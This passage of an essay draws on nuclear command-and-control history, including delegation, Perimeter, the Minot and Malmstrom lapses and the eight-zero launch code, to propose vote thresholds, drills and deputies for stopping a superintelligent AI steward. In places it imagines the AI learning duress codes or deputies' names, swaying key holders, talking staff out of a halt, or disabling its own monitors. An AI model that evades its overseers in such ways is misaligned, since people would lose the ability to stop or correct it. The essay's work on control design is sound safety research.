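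The crew can apparently fire without a code from shore, so the letter supplies only authority. A captain told to retaliate or hold fire carries out a decision the prime minister has already made, so he has less discretion than Eisenhower gave his commanders. He has more if the letter leaves the decision to his judgement. In every case, the prime minister has to choose without knowing who will attack or why.

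When a British prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened and the successor writes new ones. This prevents a new prime minister from keeping a predecessor's instructions by doing nothing, which is how Kennedy kept Eisenhower's.

### What happened on B-59

On October 27, 1962, the crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 came close to the situation that British captains prepare for. They had lost contact with Moscow, and the last news they had received suggested that war might be near. Vasily Arkhipov, who was on board, may have helped to prevent a nuclear launch. Witnesses agree that the submarine surfaced and did not fire its nuclear torpedo, but they disagree about what its captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered and when.

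The popular version is based mainly on the recollections of Vadim Orlov, who said the crisis happened while the submarine was under water. In his account, published by Mozgovoi (2002) in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, then calmed down and decided to surface. The commanders of the other submarines in the group did not believe that Savitsky had given this order.

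Other accounts place the greatest danger after B-59 had surfaced. In 2022 the National Security Archive published Arkhipov's only known public account, a talk from 1997. He described American aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, with searchlights and cannon fire that left the captain, Savitsky, blinded and confused. Arkhipov avoided discussing the nuclear torpedo, saying only that Savitsky could have dived on instinct and that everyone aboard would then have believed they were at war.

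Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky did call for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but could not get down the narrow stairway quickly because a signals officer and his equipment were in the way. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

Two men from B-59 support much of this account, but neither they nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the tower. Peace News, drawing on the historian Serhii Plokhy, reports that both men also remembered an earlier order, given while the submarine was under water. There may therefore have been two scares, and Orlov may have described the first.

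It is also unclear whether Savitsky had the right to fire. Ellsberg believes that Moscow had delegated authority to local commanders before the crisis became public. On another submarine in the group, however, a weapons security officer told his captain that he could not arm the torpedo without permission from headquarters. Savitsky, on B-59, mistakenly believed that war had started, so he might have thought such a rule no longer applied.

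### Perimeter and North Korea's law

The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which entered service in 1985. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes it as semi-automatic. Once someone switched it on, it used sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure to detect signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether a link to the leadership still worked. If the link was dead, authority to launch passed to a junior official in a protected bunker. By most accounts, the people in the bunker could then fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

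Former Soviet officials disagree about whether the system needed a person to make the final launch decision. General Varfolomey Korobushin said in 1992 that it would launch every missile automatically. General Andrian Danilevich said, also in 1992, that the leadership had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. In 1993 the missile designer Viktor Surikov said that engineers had designed one but the head of the general staff turned it down on Korobushin's advice. Most later researchers think people in the bunker had to make the final decision. A Russian commander confirmed in 2011 that the system still worked.

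Valery Yarynich, who helped develop Perimeter, argued that it could make a mistaken launch less likely. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. Without it, he might have felt he had to launch at once or lose the chance. Yarynich's argument depends on the people in the bunker being able to tell a real attack from a fault in the sensors.

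North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if a hostile attack endangers its nuclear command system. This trigger is broad, because the attack need not destroy the system or kill Kim Jong Un. The law doesn't specify whether a machine would launch the missiles or officers would carry out standing orders. In September 2023 North Korea also wrote the expansion of its nuclear forces into its constitution.

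Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, expected risky automation to appeal most to states that fear losing their ability to retaliate. They also thought it might attract a regime that fears a coup, because it would let a few trusted people control the weapons. North Korea plausibly has both motives.

### Does automation make a threat more believable?

A state might also automate its weapons to frighten others. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed enemy would usually be suicidal, so the enemy may not believe the threat. A leader who hands the decision to a machine gives up the chance to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

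Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. He made no explicit nuclear threat at first, but participants then read a version in which he threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used them. In one variant people would make the launch decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's action, and British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

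The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Those who read about the automatic system put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the other variant. In the automatic-system group, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent in the other group. The automatic-system group also put the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher.

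In February 2024 the researchers repeated the test with about 1,060 people and removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but the effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In the third experiment, in October 2024, 117 members of Parliament each read both variants. They put the chance of nuclear use at 39.1 per cent with automation and 38.5 per cent without it, which is no meaningful difference. But they were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

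Participants in the experiment were also told as fact that the system was on, an advantage the threat would lack in a real crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, acknowledge that a state would struggle to prove this and would have a reason to bluff. They call the effects "meaningful but modest". The results give some reason to worry that a leader will be tempted by such a system, but the evidence that the threat is credible is weakest for the MPs, who most resemble the people the leader would need to convince.

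### Advance authority to stop an AI

The people entitled to stop a superintelligent steward might also be dead, cut off or under duress when they were needed. A constitution could name deputies who may suspend the steward in that case. The deputies would be in much the same position as Eisenhower's commanders, so the nuclear record offers some evidence about which safeguards would restrain them.

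Narrow triggers are necessary but hard to write. Eisenhower foresaw the problem of the torpedoed carrier but still had to rely on a promise of more specific instructions. For a steward, a lost network connection would be a poor trigger, because ordinary faults would set it off. A better trigger would be that the key holders have missed several scheduled in-person meetings and the deputies have confirmed this from separate sources.

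Coercion needs a separate rule. Eisenhower's commanders lost their delegated authority as soon as they could reach the president, but a president who can be reached may still be acting under threat. If a deputy had to stand down whenever a key holder called, a kidnapper could keep the steward running by forcing the key holder to call. The key holders could agree on a secret word to signal duress, but it would fail if the kidnappers or the steward learned it.

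A ban on further delegation will probably fail if the deputies are as exposed as the people they replace, because they would have the same reason Felt had to pass on their authority. The rule should name enough alternates from the start. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each deputy has a 20 per cent chance of being out of reach in an emergency. If these chances are independent, three deputies leave only a 0.8 per cent chance that nobody can act. But if each has a 1 per cent chance per year of stopping the steward wrongly, three deputies raise that risk to about 3 per cent. The legislature should weigh both risks when it chooses the number, because deputies who add their own substitutes are likely to think mainly about the risk that nobody can act.

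Expiry dates address the failure that lasted until 1968. A deputy's authority could end when the person who granted it leaves office, as with the British letters, so that each successor has to read and reapprove the terms. (The steward's own permission to govern could also lapse unless renewed, but that is a separate safeguard.) A disputed election could leave no valid deputy at a time when a faction might try to seize the steward. A short extension, perhaps 30 days, would cover most of that gap without letting old instructions stay in force for a decade.

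American presidents resisted publishing the instructions more than any other remedy. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried that if the instructions leaked, allies would try to restrict the use of nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. But secrecy kept Congress and the voters from finding the flaws. It also reduced the deterrent value of delegation, since an enemy who does not know about the deputies may still expect a decapitating strike to work. Ellsberg makes this point in a passage of his book quoted in the Green Party's *The Doomsday Machine Summary*.

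Britain acknowledges that its letters of last resort exist but keeps their contents secret. With an AI override, though, the public should know what the deputies may do, when, and for how long, so that people can tell a lawful suspension from a coup. A legislative committee could keep the deputies' names secret. The steward could read the published rule and might discover the names, so the arrangement has to work even if the steward knows both.

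An automatic stop would need no deputies, because the steward would lose power whenever the key holders failed to send a regular signal. But it would also lose power during long silences with ordinary causes, which would be much more common than silences caused by emergencies. The British experiment tested only people, so it does not show that an automatic threat would deter an AI.

The semi-automatic version of Perimeter is a better model. Key holders who saw signs of trouble could activate the deputies' authority, and if contact then failed, the deputies would examine the evidence and decide. Yarynich's argument would also apply, because key holders who knew that someone could act after them would have less reason to shut down a useful steward at the first ambiguous warning. The deputies should also have a tested way to cancel a suspension. Ellsberg could not find a tested way to cancel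 an attack order in the Pacific.

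## Documented lapses and what a record without disaster shows

Ellsberg found officers in the Pacific passing on nuclear authority in ways that Eisenhower had opposed. Practice has also departed from the rules on locks and custody, though none of the known lapses led to a nuclear explosion. The main documented cases are American.

| Lapse | Control that failed | How long it went unnoticed | How it came to light | What changed |
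|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman unlock code reportedly set to eight zeros, until 1977 | A code that crews should have had to receive from outside | Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, learned of it in 2004 | A former launch officer described it | Crews receive the code with the launch order |
| American weapons in Greece and Turkey without PALs, 1974 | Locks that Kennedy had ordered in 1962 | Up to 12 years | The two allies came close to war | Installation finished about two years later |
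| Presidents' authentication cards mislaid | The president's custody of the card | Reportedly months in one case | Officials came to replace a card | Not publicly known |
| Six armed cruise missiles flown from Minot, 2007 | Four successive checks | More than 36 hours | A crew at the destination checked properly | Dismissals, retraining and new handling instructions |
| Cheating at Malmstrom, 2011 to 2013 | Monthly tests of launch officers | About two years | Investigators searched phones in a drug case | Less weight on perfect scores, more checks of crews at work |

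### Eight zeros

The code for a Minuteman crew's "enable" command came from a panel of eight number wheels in the launch centre. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, wrote that Strategic Air Command quietly set all eight to zero so that the lock could never delay a wartime launch. Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s, remembered that the crews' checklist included making sure nobody had dialled in any other digit. McNamara, who believed he had personally seen to it that the missiles had working locks, said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him about the zeros in January 2004.

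Ten years later the House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether the story was true. The military answered that such a code "has never been used to enable a MM [Minuteman] ICBM", according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied with Air Force documents. In the 1973 Minuteman manual, the setting for the code wheels "under normal conditions" is 00000000. The launch checklist has a step for turning the switch that sends the code, but none for entering a different code. The 1978 manual adds that step. According to a declassified history of Strategic Air Command, a project called Rivet Save moved the enable code from the launch centres to the launch order between the two manuals.

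The 1973 manual does not settle the dispute alone, because it gives the normal setting and not the setting during a launch. But together with the missing step, it fits Blair's account well. The command's history also confirms the more important part of his claim, that crews already had the code before 1977, whatever the digits were. The Air Force's denial did not address this. Blair complains that the Air Force showed Congress the newer panel without mentioning that anything had changed.

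Shortly before the denial became public, Bellovin wrote in a comment on the blog Making Light that people consider Blair "utterly credible" and that the journalist Eric Schlosser had confirmed the story with someone else. But Bellovin rejected the claim in some press reports that the zeros violated Kennedy's 1962 order, which covered weapons in Europe. He also said the Minuteman system was not a true PAL, because it blocked the normal way of launching the missile and was not built into the warhead. He concluded that a thief who took a warhead out of a silo could have used it even if the code had been a good one.

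Setting the code to zeros removed the only barrier that depended on someone outside the missile squadrons. A rogue crew would still have needed two people to turn keys and a vote from a second launch centre.

After he left the Air Force in 1974, Blair pressed it to activate the locks, arguing that terrorists might seize a launch centre. Strategic Air Command finally did so for a different reason. It wanted to let one officer sleep on duty and needed to stop the other from launching while the first slept. According to Blair, crews had long been napping against the rules, and the command wanted to save money by employing fewer of them. The staffing plan therefore closed a gap that McNamara had not known about. Air Force Global Strike Command, which is responsible for the missiles, says the National Security Agency and Strategic Command now supply the codes.

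### Missing locks and lost cards

In July 1974 Turkey invaded Cyprus after Greece's military government backed a coup there. Greece and Turkey both belonged to NATO and had American nuclear weapons on their territory. Defense Secretary Schlesinger learned that many of these weapons had no PALs and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of them. Bellovin also mentions an apparent stand-off over American weapons between the army and air force of one of the two countries.

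The account of the missing locks comes from a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary. The memoir does not name the two allies, although Greece and Turkey fit the description. Wiesner had estimated in 1962 that all the weapons in Kennedy's programme could have locks by August 1964, but the work finished in about 1976. Anyone in Washington who relied on the order and the estimate would have thought the weapons much better protected than they were.

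Presidents have sometimes lost possession of the cards they use to prove their identity. President Carter's card once went to the dry cleaner's. The FBI took President Reagan's along with his clothes after a gunman shot him in 1981. General Hugh Shelton, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in his memoirs that President Clinton's card was missing for months around 2000. Officials were supposed to inspect it every month, but they accepted an aide's word that the president had it and was busy.

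The card unlocks no weapon, so the greater danger was that a president under attack would be unable to prove his identity. The monthly inspection should have caught the problem, but the inspector accepted someone's word instead of checking the card.

### Six warheads nobody missed

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads under one wing. Its crew believed that all the cruise missiles on board were unarmed. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a panel that advises the Pentagon, explains how the mistake happened:

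1. Minot was sending missiles to Barksdale in sets of six, each set on a rack called a pylon. Staff replaced one of that day's pylons with another whose parts would expire sooner. They changed the movement plan, but not the documents that the crews worked from.
2. The crew that opened the storage building should have checked every missile before anyone did anything else, which takes about 45 minutes. It did not check properly. To save time, another crew was already connecting the trailer to its tow vehicle.
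3. The towing crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew should each have checked again, but did not follow the procedure.
4. At Barksdale, the towing crew did follow it, and found the warheads.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* adds that the aircrew checked only one of the two pylons, the unarmed one. After the plane landed, the missiles sat on the tarmac for nine hours. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), nobody noticed the warheads were missing for more than 36 hours. Senator Carl Levin pointed out that the pilots might have had to drop the missiles in bad weather without knowing that they contained plutonium.

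An armed missile looks the same from the outside as an unarmed one. Minot had once marked unarmed pylons with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring each crew to check serial numbers and sign for bomber weapons, although it still required this for missile warheads. Some crew members did not think "verify" meant they had to look.

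The four checks failed from a common cause, because every group seems to have believed the missiles were unarmed and so had the same reason not to look.

The Air Force removed seven leaders and temporarily took 90 people off nuclear duties. Three inquiries produced 132 recommendations. The Defense Science Board called for a return to signed custody records, separate storage for armed and unarmed missiles, and much broader inspections. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* reports that Larry Welch, the retired general who chaired the board's inquiry, told senators that inspections had become too limited to demonstrate readiness. In 2009 the Air Force created Global Strike Command to bring its nuclear bombers and land-based missiles under one headquarters.

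### Cheating at Malmstrom

The next scandal happened under that new headquarters. Launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana took monthly knowledge tests, and some sent one another the answers by phone. The U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) dates the cheating from as early as November 2011 to November 2013. Four officers were at the centre of it. The investigation eventually implicated 100 officers, some only because they knew about the cheating and didn't report it. It could not substantiate the allegations against nine.

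Officials said that none of the officers needed the answers to reach the 90 per cent pass mark. They cheated to score 100 because commanders sometimes promoted officers on their scores alone. According to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Cheating Linked to Flawed Leadership*, the final report also found that top commanders had tacitly condoned some rule-breakers' methods. Instructors at the missile training base had "conditioned" students to expect help on tests, the Observer-Reporter reported, so the habit probably began before the commanders who lost their jobs over it took command.

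Cheating at Malmstrom raised the scores that commanders relied on, so the Air Force lost a way of finding out whether its crews knew their work. Nobody lost control of a weapon. In April 2013, while the cheating was going on, a review gave the missile force a good rating. The Air Force's top general, Mark Welsh, wrote that he saw no sign of "a larger, hidden problem", according to PBS.

Nine leaders lost their posts, and the commander of the missile wing resigned. The Air Force said it would put less weight on classroom scores and more on how crews performed in the field. A reporter asked how it could know that officers at its other missile bases had not cheated too. General Stephen Wilson, who headed Global Strike Command, said investigators had interviewed officers there in groups and found no evidence of cheating. But investigators had discovered the Malmstrom cheating by searching phones,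 which is a much stronger test than a group interview.

Before Minot, inspections were too narrow to reveal the crews' shortcuts. Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* reports that three and a half years after Minot, the board found progress but recommended fewer inspections. The Malmstrom investigators later concluded that constant testing and inspection, meant to eliminate all human error, had made officers afraid to admit weaknesses. More inspections are useful only if the people inspected can safely admit a fault.

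### Why the lapses lasted

People usually abandoned procedures gradually, for convenience. Skipping the check at Minot saved up to 45 minutes each time and would almost always have made no difference. An all-zero code removed a possible delay in wartime and had no visible drawback in peacetime. A careful crew can look merely slow, because people who follow a safeguard against a rare event seldom see it work.

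Their leaders tended to assume that a control existed because it had been ordered. McNamara trusted locks with a code that every crew knew, and Kennedy's order did not by itself put locks on the weapons in Greece and Turkey. At Minot, no one above the base's own commanders properly reviewed the shortcuts as they developed. In each case, a senior official could have learned the truth by asking a junior officer to demonstrate the procedure.

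Secrecy kept outsiders from asking such questions. In May 2014, three airmen damaged a Minuteman missile belonging to a Wyoming base when their team chief took a step the instructions did not call for. Air Force Global Strike Command put the damage at about $1.8 million and said the public was never in danger. Experts were reviewing the nuclear force for the Pentagon that spring, but the Air Force did not tell them about the accident, according to Army Times.

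Of the cases in the table, only the Minot flight was discovered through a check designed to catch that kind of fault. The others became known by chance, through a crisis, a drug investigation, the replacement of a president's card and a former officer's account. There may well be other lapses that nobody has discovered.

Outside scrutiny has recently weakened. In October, GAO, the congressional audit office, found that staff cuts had reduced oversight of nuclear material security, according to Newhouse (2026) in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*. It also found that the agency that maintains American warheads had lost more people than it had recently hired. In August, the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports and cut the independent office that tests weapons, according to Terrill (2026) in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing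 reports amid oversight concerns*. The Pentagon's changes were not specific to nuclear weapons. Neither report describes a new lapse, but the changes they describe make lapses harder to find.

### What 81 clean years prove

Nobody is known to have set off a nuclear weapon without authority since 1945. This record is probably complete, since a nuclear explosion is much harder to hide than a lapse such as a missing lock.

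Suppose that unauthorised detonations happen at random, at a constant average rate of *r* a year. Then

chance of *T* years without one = e^(−*rT*)

The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Setting e^(−81*r*) to 0.05 gives *r* ≈ 3 ÷ 81, or about 3.7 per cent a year. This is the highest rate that the record does not rule out by this standard, and the actual risk may be far lower.

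| True rate per year | Chance of 81 clean years | Chance of at least one detonation in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 1% |
| 0.86% | 50% | 8% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 31% |

A clean record is almost as likely in the second row as in the first, although the risk in the second row is ten times higher. It would take about 3,000 clean years to lower the upper bound to 0.1 per cent a year.

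The rate has surely not been constant, because the number of weapons and the quality of their locks have both changed. One alternative is to assume a constant risk per weapon. If the world's arsenals since 1945 add up to roughly two million weapon-years, the bound is 3 ÷ 2,000,000 per weapon per year. For today's arsenal of about 12,000 weapons, that comes to 1.8 per cent a year. This bound is still only weakly reassuring, and the calculation assumes that an unlocked bomb in 1958 was no more dangerous than a modern one.

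### Are near misses good news?

Defenders of the system can reply that a bare count leaves out most of the evidence, because it does not show how many barriers were left when something went wrong. At Minot, an accidental nuclear explosion would have required a crash or other serious accident, and then a failure of the warhead's own safety devices. American design rules limit the chance of that failure to one in a million per weapon. If the warheads met that standard, then even if a bomber carrying six of them crashed every year, the chance of a nuclear explosion would be at most about six in a million a year.

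This argument is good where engineers have tested each barrier and the barriers fail for different reasons, but it is much weaker for deliberate misuse. An analyst in 1970 who assumed that a Minuteman crew had to guess an eight-digit code would have put the chance of success on one try at 1 in 100 million. If Blair is right, the crew knew the code, so the analyst should have given this barrier no weight.

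Near misses can also support opposite conclusions. In 1961 a B-52 carrying two large bombs crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and all but one of the safety mechanisms in one bomb failed. An optimist can point to the mechanism that held, but a single case cannot show how often the last mechanism would hold in similar crashes.

Sagan argued in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* that organisations learn badly from such events. The causes are often unclear, people who fear blame report selectively, and secrecy keeps the lessons from spreading. Managers can then treat a near miss as proof that the system works.

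The response to Minot partly supports his view. General Daniel Darnell told the senators that there was "never any unsafe condition" and blamed poor leadership and discipline among a small group at the two bases. In its review, the U.S. Air Force (2008) called nuclear safety and security "sound" but in need of strengthening. Yet the Defense Science Board quoted warnings from 1995, 1998 and 2006 about declining attention to nuclear weapons, and found that the Pentagon had done little in response.

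Blair cites a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, from broken equipment to deliberate rule-breaking. A high total is not necessarily a bad sign, because a force that reports 300 faults a year may be safer than one that reports 30 and hides the rest. Without some independent measure of how many faults go unreported, the total is weak evidence about safety.

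The Air Force learned from some of its failures, and the crew at Barksdale showed that an old procedure can still work when people follow it. But the record supports Sagan's view that lessons were slow to reach the people who needed them. Layered design is a reason to think the true risk is well below 3.7 per cent a year, though how far below depends on whether the layers are in place in practice.

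### Testing an override

A clean record would be even less informative for an AI override than for nuclear controls. The nuclear record at least includes decades of people handling real weapons, whereas an override for a superintelligent steward could go years without failing because nobody had tried to use it.

Key holders can produce better evidence by holding drills. If they succeed in *n* independent drills and never fail, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of failure is

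1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After a year of successful monthly drills, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 22 per cent. It takes about 300 successes, with no failures, to bring it down to 1 per cent. These figures also apply only to the conditions in the drills. Three hundred rehearsals at noon on a weekday, with every key holder warned in advance, would provide little evidence about how the procedure would work on a night when two of them were missing.

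A realistic drill would therefore come without warning, use the real codes and communication links, and actually suspend some of the steward's powers for a few hours. Someone should then check the machines in person, because a status page showing "stopped" is no more reliable than the sheet of paper on the pylon at Minot. Hospitals and other users would need backup services during the drill, and it would be better to find any inadequate backups then than in an emergency.

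Outsiders should design the drills and judge the results, because the steward's operators would be tempted to choose tests they could pass. Officials whose careers depended on a perfect score would have the same motive to cheat as the officers at Malmstrom. The testers would need a budget that neither the operators nor the steward could cut, and the freedom to question junior technicians without their managers in the room. Technicians who reported a fault should not lose their jobs for it.

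The testers should also publish the failures. In the summer of 2013, guards at a nuclear missile base failed a drill in which they had to retake a captured silo quickly. The drill exposed a weakness, but as Ploughshares' *Critical Deficiency Seen in Air Force Nuclear Missile Security* (2014) notes, the public heard about it the following May, after the Associated Press obtained an internal review. For AI override tests, the law could require a public report within perhaps 90 days, stating how long each step took and which controls failed. The testers could withhold details that would help an attacker until engineers had fixed the fault, but the law should also set a deadline for releasing those details, or an embarrassing failure could stay secret indefinitely.

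## Why a stop order needs different thresholds from a launch order

Locks, codes and second signatures make it harder to use a nuclear weapon. If a key is missing or an officer refuses, the weapon isn't used, which is almost always what everyone wants. With an AI override, by contrast, the steward is already running and the keys are needed to stop it, so a missing key leaves the steward in power. Each extra consent required makes a needless stop less likely, but it also makes a harmful steward harder to stop.

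Some existing rules make stopping easier than acting. For example, a single Minuteman crew can inhibit another crew's lone launch vote. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which contains the two-person rule for biometric matches, also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it safely. It does not require a second person to agree to the halt. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) consider it debatable how well that provision would work in practice.

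### Five key holders

Imagine five key holders who vote independently. If the steward is sound but something has raised an alarm, each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly voting to stop it. If a stop is needed, each has a 20 per cent chance of failing to vote for one, perhaps because they are ill, unconvinced or afraid of the consequences. These figures are invented, but they show how the two errors trade off. If *v* is each person's chance of voting to stop, then

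chance of at least *k* votes = the sum, for *i* from *k* to 5, of C(5, *i*) × *v*ⁱ × (1 − *v*)⁵⁻ⁱ

where C(5, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people out of five. The value of *v* is 0.05 when the steward is sound and 0.80 when a stop is needed. If the rule requires three votes, for example, a needed stop fails when nobody, one person or two people vote for it. Those chances are 0.03, 0.64 and 5.12 per cent, which add up to 5.8 per cent.

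| Votes required | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance of failing to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 67% |

If all five key holders must agree to a stop order, a harmful steward would keep running about two times out of three, even though each key holder is 80 per cent reliable. The same rule would look suitably cautious for a launch order.

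The chances in the table apply to each alarm. Over a year with ten false alarms, a one-vote rule has a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one wrongful stop. With two votes the chance is 20 per cent, and with three it is about 1 per cent.

The very low chance of a missed stop under the one-vote rule also depends on the key holders failing to vote independently of one another. If 5 per cent of their failures have a common cause, the formula used earlier for launch crews gives 0.05 × 0.20 + (0.95 × 0.20)⁵, or about 1 per cent. That is about thirty times the figure in the table, and a steward that could influence the key holders might raise it much further.

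### Pausing and dissolving

The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does, weighted by how often the key holders face the situation where it can occur. If the weighted harms of wrongful and missed stops are equal, two votes give the lowest expected harm. Three votes are better if the weighted harm of wrongful stops is more than about 2.4 times that of missed stops, four if it is more than about 180 times, and unanimity only if it is more than about 14,000 times. One vote is best if the weighted harm of missed stops is more than 32 times that of wrongful ones.

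A short pause and a permanent dissolution fall at different points on this scale. Suppose that 1 alarm in 100 is genuine, that a needless one-day pause does 1 unit of harm, and that failing to pause a harmful steward does 1,000. The expected harm per alarm with two votes is

0.99 × 1 × 0.0226 + 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.0067 ≈ 0.09

One vote gives 0.23 and three give 0.58, so two is the best number.

A mistaken dissolution does far more harm, say 1,000 units, because people permanently lose the steward's services. Failing to dissolve a harmful steward may do less, say 100 units, if a pause is already in force and the key holders can vote again. With these figures and the same share of genuine alarms, requiring four votes is best. If an inquiry during the pause raised the chance of a harmful steward to one half, three would be enough.

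These results assume that a pause is reversible, meaning that engineers can restart the steward and people can manage without it in the meantime. A faction could repeat short pauses until they amounted to a dissolution, so a pause ordered by one or two people should end after a few days and require more votes to repeat. Restarting early should also require several votes, or one supporter of the steward could cancel every pause.

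Correcting the steward also calls for a high threshold, because a faction could use that power to redirect it.

The European Union sets a low threshold for a mild step, the review of a draft law. As Rost recounts, national parliaments can object that a draft EU law deals with something their own countries should decide. If parliaments holding a third of the votes object within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the draft, but it may keep it unchanged. Objections from twelve parliaments first reached the threshold in 2012, over a proposal on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal but insisted that it did so because governments did not support it. A steward's operators should have less freedom to carry on than the Commission has, so the pause should take effect before the review begins.

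### Who may order a stop

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, consider a single AI system that serves several stakeholders. They suggest that some systems might need every stakeholder's consent to be shut down, while for others any one stakeholder might have the right to order a shutdown. They do not recommend either rule for every system.

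Critch and Krueger argue for individual control partly as a way to prevent a race. If one institute fears the risks that another will take with a new AI, each could give the other some control over how it uses the technology. The simplest mechanism is a computer that will not run until several people have entered their passwords, so any of them can block it by refusing. Critch and Krueger compare this to a hiring committee, which usually rejects a candidate whom one member strongly opposes. But rejecting a candidate leaves a company no worse off than before, while stopping a steward in service takes away something people already use.

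Critch and Krueger also see dangers in letting stakeholders shut down an AI system. Stakeholders who often disagreed might shut it down so frequently that it became useless. Someone who gained access to the shutdown mechanism could threaten a shutdown to extract concessions. They would therefore give access only to secure and trustworthy institutions, and would make that access revocable. They also imagine an AI that manages a city's electricity and obeys one person's mistaken decision to shut it down, causing many deaths.

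A committee also needs a way to talk privately. A member with suspicions about the steward may hesitate to propose a shutdown if the others might reject it and the steward might find out. In the example of the five key holders, that reluctance would raise each holder's chance of failing to vote above 20 per cent. Any one member should therefore be able to call a closed meeting, even where stopping the steward takes several votes.

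A more detailed proposal combines individual and collective control by requiring more approval the longer a stop lasts. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government has brought the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking, into a single project. An emergency halt to a training run would work like this:

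1. Any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent risk tells a designated contact, who stops the run. The contact has no dealings with the model, so that it cannot talk them out of it.
2. The person who raised the alarm justifies it to the project's compliance and risk teams, perhaps within an hour.
3. If the threat seems credible, it goes within several more hours to the project's board and a senior official in the executive branch.
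4. If nobody resolves the concern lower down, the board decides whether to extend the pause. Before training resumes, the technical teams must give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable.

The president could also order a halt alone, but only through the same contact, because the data centres would have no outside connection to carry a remote signal. The board would need a supermajority to move a model past certain checkpoints, such as its first use inside the project. On a nine-member board with a two-thirds rule, four members could keep a model from advancing.

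Hastings-Woodhouse bases the idea of a stop that anyone can order on industrial practice. A worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it, and construction firms often let employees refuse dangerous work. An employee might abuse this power to sabotage the project, but the stop would need senior approval to continue past the first hour, which would limit the damage. Letting staff only request a pause would be safe if reviewers always had time to answer before the danger became irreversible.

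The contact is the weak point. If that person has a 20 per cent chance of failing to act, a needed halt will fail at least 20 per cent of the time, however many employees raise the alarm. A second contact, able to act alone and failing independently, would cut that minimum to 4 per cent. The comparison with a steward is also incomplete, because stopping a training run mostly wastes computing time, while stopping a steward could leave people without electricity. The escalating approvals would work well for a steward in service, but letting any employee stop it would be reasonable only if backups could take over at once.

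In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose an "Off Switch", which is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let a legitimate authority halt dangerous AI development and deployment around the world, for decades if necessary. It would have several levels, with halts of different lengths that covered different activities. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley that considers extinction a likely result of the present course of AI development.

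Barnett and Scher don't set a threshold. They ask who should control the switch, what the chain of command should be, and how to balance false alarms against missed dangers. Having several levels of halt makes the last question easier, because a brief halt to one kind of training can have a lower threshold than a worldwide moratorium. The chain of command matters as much as the vote. If an order must pass through four offices, each with a 90 per cent chance of carrying it out, it takes effect only about 66 per cent of the time.

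They also worry that a government could use the switch to seize power, or that a misaligned AI might use it to turn off other AI systems, possibly including those that monitor it. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

### Permission that runs out

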